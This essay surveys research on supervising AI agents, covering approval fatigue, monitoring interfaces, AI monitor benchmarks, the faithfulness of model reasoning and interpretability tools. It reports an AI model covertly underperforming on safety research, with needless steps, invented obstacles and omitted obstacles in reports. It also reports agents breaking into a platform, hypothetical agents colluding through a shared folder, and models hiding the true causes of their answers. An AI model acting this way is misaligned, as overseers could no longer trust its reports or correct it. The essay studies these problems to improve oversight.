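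Twelve people then used the system to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices, with all three tasks running at the same time. They liked editing the plan, mainly because it let them add their own preferences. Some were frustrated when the agent ignored later changes, and one who looked away found it hard to work out what had happened.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the results were wrong, apparently in the same sessions. Leaving out runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve price comparisons. In the failed pizza order, the plan was sound and the participant was right to check the log, which listed three items as added to the basket. The participant believed the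 log, but the basket in the browser held only two items.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lets people revise an agent's plan as they learn from the results. The plan is part of a shared document, and the user can assign each step to the agent or to themselves. After the agent completes a step, the user can edit the output, run the step again or change the steps that follow. A researcher might let the agent search for papers, add two that it missed, then have it summarise the corrected list.

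In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, Cocoa made the agent easier to steer than a chat program did and was just as easy to use. Seven researchers then used it for a week in their own work and found it valuable to divide the steps explicitly. These results are mainly about directability and do not show that people caught more of the agent's mistakes. Someone who has to check each step also cannot leave the agent to work overnight.

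No plan can settle every choice in advance. Suh and colleagues' interviewees said that written plans left open which hypotheses to pursue and how to resolve ambiguities. Approving a plan may also make people too confident in the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not help them trust the agent appropriately.

### Approvals and approval fatigue

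Many agents also ask for permission before certain actions. Magentic-UI's developers sort types of action into three groups. The agent can take harmless actions, such as scrolling a page, without asking. It must always ask before irreversible ones, such as uploading a file. For actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a separate language model decides whether the agent must ask.

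Four of the 12 participants said they wanted to approve payments, and one of these four also mentioned emails. But half of the 12 thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Several were annoyed at having to approve a change of plan they had just asked for. Some also wanted a third option besides yes and no, so that they could correct the agent instead of just stopping it.

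When approval requests are frequent and nearly always harmless, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this approval fatigue. For example, if an agent takes 200 actions an hour and one in ten needs approval, a request arrives every three minutes. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the supervisor should refuse about once in 50 hours of work, after approving 999 harmless requests.

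Frequent requests for confirmation interrupt the work, but an agent that waits until the end can build on an early mistake and make it harder to fix. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Zhou and colleagues on this trade-off. Pausing at milestones is a reasonable compromise if they come just before the agent commits to something. For instance, an agent could stop after choosing how to measure success and before running 40 experiments with that measure.

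Rules that require approval only for irreversible actions miss some of the most important choices. If an agent decides to sample only 20 items, it can easily undo that limit, so a permission system would probably allow it. The limit does harm when someone relies on the result before anyone notices the limit. Designers should therefore make agents wait for approval before actions that could do immediate damage, but usually let them make choices that could change the meaning of the result, as long as they report them.

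### Watching the work live

A live view is meant to make the log easier to follow as it grows. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents one for people who run several agents at once. The main screen is a drawing of an office with a desk for each agent. At each desk, the user can open the files the agent has produced, a plain view of the commands, a timeline of how long each activity took, and a feed that separates the agent's reasoning from its tool calls and their results. The user can also interrupt the agent with a new instruction.

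Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about two completed runs, using AgentGUI for one and an existing dashboard for the other. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93 percent correctly with AgentGUI and 80 percent with the dashboard, although one participant's score of 50 percent lowered the dashboard average.

This is good evidence that the layout helps people look things up. But the participants were given questions and guidance on where to find the answers, whereas a supervisor first has to realise there is something to ask. Woods and Sarter's test of a good display is whether it helps people notice a problem they weren't looking for. Nobody watched a live run either, so the study does not show whether AgentGUI helps people intervene in time.

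AgentGUI also has an automated manager, a language model that compares an agent's work with the task and sends the work back if something is missing. In an experiment with small models, one check by the manager raised the share of completed work from 44 to 78 percent for one model and from 92 to 98 percent for the most capable one. The scoring program checked only whether the required files existed, not whether their contents were correct. The manager can spare the supervisor some routine checking, but someone still has to watch for the manager's own mistakes.

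Pu and colleagues' Sidecar is a second assistant beside the main chat that reads the agent's work as it happens, points out decisions the agent has made and suggests alternatives. In a study with 16 people, users switched away from the task less and felt more involved. They also noticed things they had forgotten to specify, which they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. But they reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. Suggestions about steps too far ahead were the most tiring.

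A supervisor who spots a problem may not be able to correct it during the run. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent didn't work, so he had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A live view is most useful when stopping the agent early would save a lot of time or prevent harm.

### Layered summaries of a finished run

People who return to a finished run need to find the important parts without reading everything. A layered summary starts with an overview and lets them open the details they want. Wu and colleagues describe DiLLS, a system by Sheng and colleagues that does this for developers diagnosing a failure. It shows the overall plan and how far the agent got, then the actions within each part, and then the individual operations.

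Suh and colleagues' system, Atlas, applies the idea to research. It draws an agent's run as a tree with the research goal at the root. Each point on the tree is one turn of the agent's work, and opening it shows what the agent did, why, and what it produced. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, those it put off and those it ruled out, with the recorded reasons. A user can trace a surprising finding back to the experiment and decision behind it.

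Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on topics of their own, one with Atlas and one with an ordinary chat and file viewer. The runs had lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for how well participants could see the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Median workload was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it, on a 20-point scale.

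The text in the ordinary viewer included the same rejected and postponed directions, but participants often failed to find them. This clearly illustrates the difference between data availability and observability.

The study measured only what participants felt, not whether they caught more of the agent's mistakes. Six participants used Atlas for about a week afterwards, and their experience offers some encouraging evidence. One had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to obtain the intended data.

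Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give a good reason not to rely on ratings. They first tested three summaries of finished runs with 12 people. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart made the agent's approach easy to follow, but it could hide mistakes in how the agent carried it out.

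The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Another 12 people found errors faster with it than with the old display, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by more than four fifths of a standard deviation. These figures are rough because there were so few participants, but a tidy summary may make people feel they have checked something when they have not.

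Wu and colleagues got more favourable results with Trace2Flow, a system that redraws a finished run as a graph, with boxes for the operations and lines for the information passing between them. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed runs that contained mistakes, some in the user's request and some in the agent's work. They understood the runs better and detected more errors when they had the graph. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence, which may explain why they did better than people using the flowchart. A graph can show users where to look, but they still have to open the file or result behind the box.

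### Reports that tie choices to evidence

A more selective approach is to report only the choices that could change the result, each with evidence the supervisor can check. For the agent that studied why customers were leaving, an invented report might contain these entries:

| Choice | Why it matters | Evidence to open |
|---|---|---|
| Counted customers as lost after 30 days without a purchase | The loss rate is 18 percent; after 90 days it would be 11 percent | Both calculations |
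| Left out 1,840 customers with no recorded age | Most of them opened their accounts before 2015 | The filter, and the customer counts before and after |
| Used last year's prices for one region | This year's file would not open | The error message and the file used instead |

The supervisor can read this in a minute and may object only to the 30-day rule. The evidence should come from the files and tools wherever possible, because an agent's account of its own reasoning may be untrue. In the pizza order, another sentence from the agent would not have revealed the missing item either.

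The difficulty is deciding what belongs in the report. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, study AI monitors that make this selection. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, tests monitors on software projects in three ways:

- **SpecGAP** removes requirements from a project's description. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the shortened description no longer specifies.
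- **SilentSwap** leaves the description alone but changes five behaviours in the code. Each change passes the project's existing tests, and the monitor has to find it.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses 100 real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor sees only what came before the objection, and has to identify the choice and the evidence for it.

SilentSwap is relevant to the developers who treat passing tests as proof. In one example, a change replaces an exact comparison of answers with a looser comparison of meaning, so the score measures something different even though the program still runs and the score looks normal.

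Sun and colleagues also propose a way to prepare the record of a run for the monitor. Their method splits the record into small pieces, each linked to its source. It then groups what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it replied, and connects related groups. The method uses fixed rules for this rather than a language model, so it cannot invent events, although it can still connect them badly. The monitor reads the organised evidence and lists the choices that the user should check.

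The researchers tried this with eight language models. On the real sessions, the score for identifying the right choice rose for seven of them, including from 0.378 to 0.480 for Claude Sonnet 5 but only from 0.480 to 0.493 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best score with the method was 0.518 out of a possible 1. A measure of whether the monitor found the right evidence improved for all eight.

These monitors would therefore still miss or misdescribe many of the choices that users objected to. A supervisor who reads only the monitor's report could be worse off than one who also samples the log, because a short report that lists no problems could mean either that the run was sound or that the monitor failed. The benchmark also tests only the models, not the people reading their reports. Its real sessions contain only choices that a user noticed and disliked, so, like pilots' voluntary reports, they omit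 problems that nobody noticed.

Even so, this approach is the best suited to showing what the agent decided without instruction. A sensible trial would be to plant several harmful choices in long runs, then compare how many of those choices people catch using the report, a layered summary and the plain log.

### Agents working in groups

A supervisor of many agents also needs to know how they affect one another, and viewing each agent separately can hide this. In a hypothetical example, a company tests 1,000 agents at once, each meant to work in isolation on its own copy of the same exercise. Some find a folder they can all reach, leave messages there and begin to work together on something outside the exercise.

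Each agent's log might contain only a few ordinary-looking entries about reading and writing a file. The supervisor would have to compare many logs to see that the agents were cooperating, and spending one minute on each of the 1,000 agents would take nearly 17 hours. A supervisor who believed the agents were isolated would also have little reason to compare their logs.

A display for a group of agents should show which agents exchange information and whether many of them have begun to pursue something outside their task. If the agents are meant to be isolated, any contact should trigger an immediate alert. Detecting contact is much easier than judging the content of each message, but it works only if the system records every channel the agents can use.

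Groups of agents also make it harder to tell which agent decided what. Suh and colleagues point out that an outcome may result from exchanges among several agents rather than from a single step. A tree with one decision at each branch would not represent this well.

### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that current agents weaken the human oversight they depend on. Developers cannot test everything a flexible agent might do, so they rely on users to catch mistakes as the agent works. But users are also trying to get their own jobs done, and the agent produces more than they can follow, so they approve requests out of habit, without much thought. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill to judge it, and newcomers may never acquire that skill. If developers train new models on these users' approvals, the models may learn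 from poor judgments.

This applies Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants to agents and adds the feedback into training. Its claims about the volume of work and people's shortcuts are well supported. The claim about lost skill is less certain, because much of the evidence comes from other automation or from people using chatbots. The interviews with developers support the claim about shortcuts, but they are not fully independent evidence, because Samir Passi is an author of both papers.

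Oversight may be moving to other parts of the work rather than disappearing. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did little live monitoring, but they set limits beforehand, argued with the agent about its plan and designed tests. The researchers call the developers' shortcuts necessary adaptations, not laziness. An agent that needs constant attention is also of little use; one participant in the Magentic-UI study said that watching all the time "defeats the whole purpose".

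Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at points that need careful thought, and to provide interfaces that help people regain understanding after an absence. They also want employers to rotate supervisors, keep their professional skills in use and train them to recognise fatigue. They do not ask people to watch all the time. The disagreement is mainly about whether people who review selectively can stay good at reviewing.

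Better displays may not solve the problem, because people respond to them by delegating more. Everyone Suh and colleagues interviewed delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive. That is reasonable if they can judge the decisions, but risky if the display has only made them more confident.

The longest of the interface studies lasted about a week, so none of them could detect a gradual loss of skill. An organisation could measure it by occasionally planting harmless errors in agents' work and recording how many its supervisors catch. If the share falls over several months while the agents and the errors stay comparable, the supervisors are becoming either less attentive or less skilled. To help tell which, the organisation could ask them to find an error in a run they know is faulty. Supervisors who are still skilled should be able to find it.

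## Checking whether an AI system's account of itself is true

Most displays for supervising AI agents rely partly on what the agent wrote about its own work. If that account is untrue, a better layout won't correct it. A supervisor can check the agent's claims about what it did against files and tool results, but its claims about why it did it are harder to check because no file contains the reason.

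### Why a model's explanation can be wrong

An airliner's mode annunciator takes its labels from the software that flies the aircraft. Pilots may overlook or misunderstand "HOLD", but the label is correct unless something has broken, because the autothrottle's state determines it.

Nothing forces a language model's explanation of an answer to match the calculations that produced the answer. The model generates the explanation like any other text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The calculations also have no readable specification, so an analyst cannot use a model checker, as Rushby did for autopilots, to compare them with the explanation.

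Reasoning text, which a model writes before it answers or acts, is more promising than an explanation written afterwards. The model reads this text as it continues, so the text can affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal by Levy and colleagues to regard the text as an "externalized computational state" rather than as a message to a reader. Like a person's notes on a long calculation, reasoning text can be essential to the result and still leave out some of the work that produced it.

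Researchers call an account faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. They cannot observe that process in full, so they test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the input or by asking a reader to predict the model's behaviour.

### Changing the input

A tester can change one detail of the input and see whether the answer changes. If it does, that detail influenced the answer, and the tester can check whether the system's reasoning text mentions the detail.

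In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a simple test of Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. They asked the model for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave one. When they added a formula to its instructions that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number, such as 42, but never mentioned the reward. The effect depended on small details of the instructions and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

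Most studies add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. They then take the cases where the hint changed the model's answer and count how often the reasoning text acknowledges the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites rates from their study as low as 25 percent for some kinds of hint, while *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the rate below 20 percent.

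A later experiment with 12 other models seems to contradict this. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that the models acknowledged the hint in 87.5 percent of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6 percent of their final answers. But the researchers counted keywords, and a model can use the right keyword without admitting that the hint decided its answer. The gap between the two figures is more informative because it shows how much a supervisor can miss by reading only the final answer.

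The tester can also work in reverse, by changing the reason the model gave and seeing whether the answer changes too. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the model's behaviour on both the original and the altered input matches what the reasoning implies. Suppose an agent reports that it left 1,840 customers out of an analysis because their ages were missing. The tester can fill in plausible ages and run the analysis again. If the agent still leaves those customers out, the missing ages were not the whole reason. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the tester needs several runs both with and without the change.

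Planted hints are artificial, and newer models follow them less often, which leaves fewer cases to study. But models also give unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Its own experiments with ordinary prompts also found reasoning that gave no false cause but left out an important part of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted what the model did.

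A tester can only change details that somebody suspects. In the odd-numbers example, the researchers knew what to change because they had planted the cause themselves. A supervisor looking into an agent's strange decision may have to choose from thousands of lines of instructions, files and messages.

### Predicting the next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases, as a faithful explanation should. This test does not require guessing the cause.

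Here is an invented example. An AI model decides whether an insurer should pay a claim at once or refer it to a member of staff. It refers a claim of £2,400 for a stolen bicycle and explains that the amount is over £2,000. The tester changes one or two details, such as the amount or the age of the policy, and asks a reader what the model will decide now. The reader predicts once without the explanation and once with it. Then the tester gives the altered claim to the model to find out who was right. After 100 claims, each with its own explanation, the invented results are:

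| | Right with the explanation | Wrong with the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Wrong without it | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The explanations raised the reader's accuracy from 70 to 82 percent. Only 30 predictions had room for improvement, so Mayne and colleagues would divide the gain by that room:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without) = (0.82 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.40

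A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they did not help, and a negative score means they made predictions less accurate overall. If these explanations were worthless, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur only about 2 percent of the time. But the score of 0.40 does not show that the explanation turned a correct prediction into a wrong one on six claims. A tester should report those claims separately, since a supervisor would have been better off not reading the explanation in those cases.

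Mayne and colleagues ran the test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions based on real records, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to resign. The altered cases came from the same records and differed from the originals in at most two details. Five AI models, some of them among the 18 tested, acted as readers.

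Every model's explanations helped readers, with normalised gains from 11 to 37 percent. The conclusion was the same when readers saw reasoning text instead of an explanation written for the user. Gains varied by subject, averaging 43 percent for questions about diabetes and 6 percent for moral dilemmas.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points of normalised gain. This is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about its decisions that an outsider's explanations lack. The small difference also means that most of the benefit came from having a sensible reason for the answer, whichever model wrote it.

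In roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing the explanation. One such case was a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which broke that principle and again killed the men.

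These results come from short questions on which the models had no obvious reason to misreport their thinking. They are averages, so they offer little assurance about a rare, dangerous case. The readers were themselves AI models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes a similar test that included human readers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. Nobody seems to have run the test on long agent tasks, where readers would have to predict a series of actions rather than a yes or no.

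### What makes reasoning text more or less faithful

Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful seems to depend mostly on whether the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when performance depends on it. It also cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that a model's reasoning can be "performative", continuing long after the model has settled on its answer.

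One way to test whether a model uses its written reasoning is to insert a mistake into it. If the mistake carries through to the answer, the model was relying on that step. If the answer is still correct, the model probably reached it some other way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses this method and finds that task difficulty affects how much the answer depends on the written reasoning.

A supervisor can therefore trust the working shown for a long calculation more than the reason given for a quick choice. But some quick choices matter a great deal, such as using 20 samples instead of 2,000, which an agent can decide without writing anything down.

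Faithfulness also depends on the kind of model. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without that training, although the comparison used only one kind of hint. The effect of size is less clear. In Mayne and colleagues' test, larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no such trend. Even for a single model, faithfulness can depend on the wording and position of a cue, as *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports.

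Developers could also train models to explain themselves more faithfully. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* suggests rewarding a model when its behaviour on altered inputs matches its stated reasoning. Developers would then need a different test to measure the result, because the model might have learned to pass the one used in training without becoming more faithful elsewhere.

### How often it reveals the reason for an action

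For a supervisor, the important cases are those in which the model doesn't do what it was told. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how three older models reasoned when they were supposed to stick to a source but had grounds to reject it. In 65 percent of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure and depart from its content without comment. DeepSeek-V3 mostly did as instructed.

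A supervisor who knew the original instruction could have learned from Claude's text that Claude had disobeyed it and why. GPT-4o's text would have given the supervisor no warning. To a supervisor who did not know the instruction, even Claude's text would have looked like responsible fact-checking.

A more serious case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that the model did worse work when it believed a task was safety research. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In a test with matched coding tasks, it met about 10 percent of the hidden criteria when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16 percent when the work was described as capabilities research.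 In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's reasoning text contained no obvious decision to underperform.

The text sometimes contained a brief ethical doubt, but a reader would have had to know that such doubts preceded poor work. Marcus Williams of OpenAI suggested that the model may find these tasks suspicious but not want to refuse them openly, and said there was no evidence of a strategy. OpenAI could measure the behaviour quite precisely but could not be sure of the reason for it.

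Final reports can also be unreliable. According to OpenAI's safety document for the GPT-6.2 models, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), these models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

### Whether to rely on reasoning text

The best argument for relying on reasoning text is that investigators have found it very useful. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an outside investigation and said it would have been greatly hampered without the reasoning transcripts, Infobae reports in *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). Reasoning text is also inexpensive, needs no special tools, and can point to a cause that nobody had thought to test.

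The main argument against relying on a model's written reasoning is that it may be getting less informative. The same article quotes OpenAI's finding that problems are substantially harder to detect from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from earlier models' reasoning. Anthropic has found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. More capable models will need written reasoning less for any given task, so if its faithfulness depends on that need, it may become less faithful.

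These arguments are compatible, because reasoning text that reveals a problem is much stronger evidence than reasoning text that reveals none. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one run in 100 contains a harmful decision, and that the reasoning text reveals it in a quarter of those runs, with no false alarms. Any harmful decision the text reveals is then real, but if the text reveals none, the chance that the run contains one falls only from 1 percent to about 0.75 percent. If the text revealed nine in ten harmful decisions, the chance would fall to about 0.1 percent. An investigator with a known incident can therefore learn a lot from reasoning text, but a supervisor should not treat innocent-looking text as proof that a run is safe.

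### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity instead of what it writes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces more words. The activations contain information that the model may never write down, but people cannot read them directly.

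Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method uses two more language models, both built from copies of the one under study. The first, the verbaliser, describes an activation in English. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to recover the activation's numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the verbaliser has to put as much of the activation's content as it can into words.

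The researchers first trained both models on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be processing as it read a passage. In some early experiments without this step, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text that was useless to people. The score still went up because the reconstructor could use the text.

The score is the fraction of variance explained. If h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation, then:

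fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Guessing the average activation every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

That does not mean that 60 to 80 percent of the statements are true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the score compares lists of numbers, not claims. A false sentence can still help the reconstructor if it is roughly on topic.

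In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether that model believes it is being tested. An investigator can ask about a specific suspicion, but the question itself can bias the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar systems, simple rewording changed scores by up to 10 percent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that these systems can have blind spots for particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) finds that the confidence they state in their answers does not reflect how uncertain they are.

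### Checking the translations

The simplest check is to compare a translation with the text the model was reading. Translations often invent details. For example, one wrongly described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) reports that translations were about 64 percent accurate on general themes and 24 percent on specific details such as quotations and numbers. Claims that recur at several neighbouring points in the text are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and are suspicious of details that appear only once.

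This check covers only claims about the input. To test a claim about what the model is planning, researchers can edit the translation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the end of a couplet's first line, "grab it", and the translation suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the translation, converted the original and edited translations back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then wrote a line about a mouse instead. In the test with odd and even numbers, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the same way, and the model gave odd numbers more often.

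Other evidence can confirm a translation. When an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian, the translations suggested that, well before it replied, it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples that paired English questions with answers in other languages.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method for tracing causes inside the model supported this. The translations referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

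There is no direct way to check whether a model privately believes it is being tested, so the researchers varied how obvious the test was. The translations mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and making an evaluation more realistic tended to reduce these mentions. The mentions appeared in more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned testing in its own text. The translations are therefore useful for comparing evaluations, but not for estimating the probability that the model believes it is being tested. In one evaluation, the translations detected this belief less often than the model's own text did, apparently because the researchers had translated only 50 tokens of each long response.

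The tools have been less impressive at complete investigations. In one test, AI investigators had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately flawed model. Those with translations but no access to the model's training data succeeded in 12 percent of runs, according to The Decoder. That rate is low, but it is progress, since other tools almost never succeeded. In a separate evaluation on a small model, Qwen3-8B, *Would this change your answer?* found that interpretability tools, which are used to study a model's internal activity, gave no improvement.

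Translation also takes a lot of computation. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines, so translating all of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens. A transcript of that length is about the practical limit, and a long agent run can be much longer. An investigator therefore has to choose which moments to translate, and may miss an important one.

### What the tools can do as of December 2026

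Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them down into understandable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

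According to Lindsey, it has proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but translating internal activity into text is proving practical. Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitoring models in use. They also help with investigations of unwanted behaviour, which often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

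The company has an interest in the tools' success, but this assessment is cautious and fits the published error rates. For now, a translation is most useful as a source of hypotheses. For example, if a translation indicates that an agent skipped a file because it thought the file was a test, an investigator can change the file's name and contents, rerun the task and see whether the agent still skips it.
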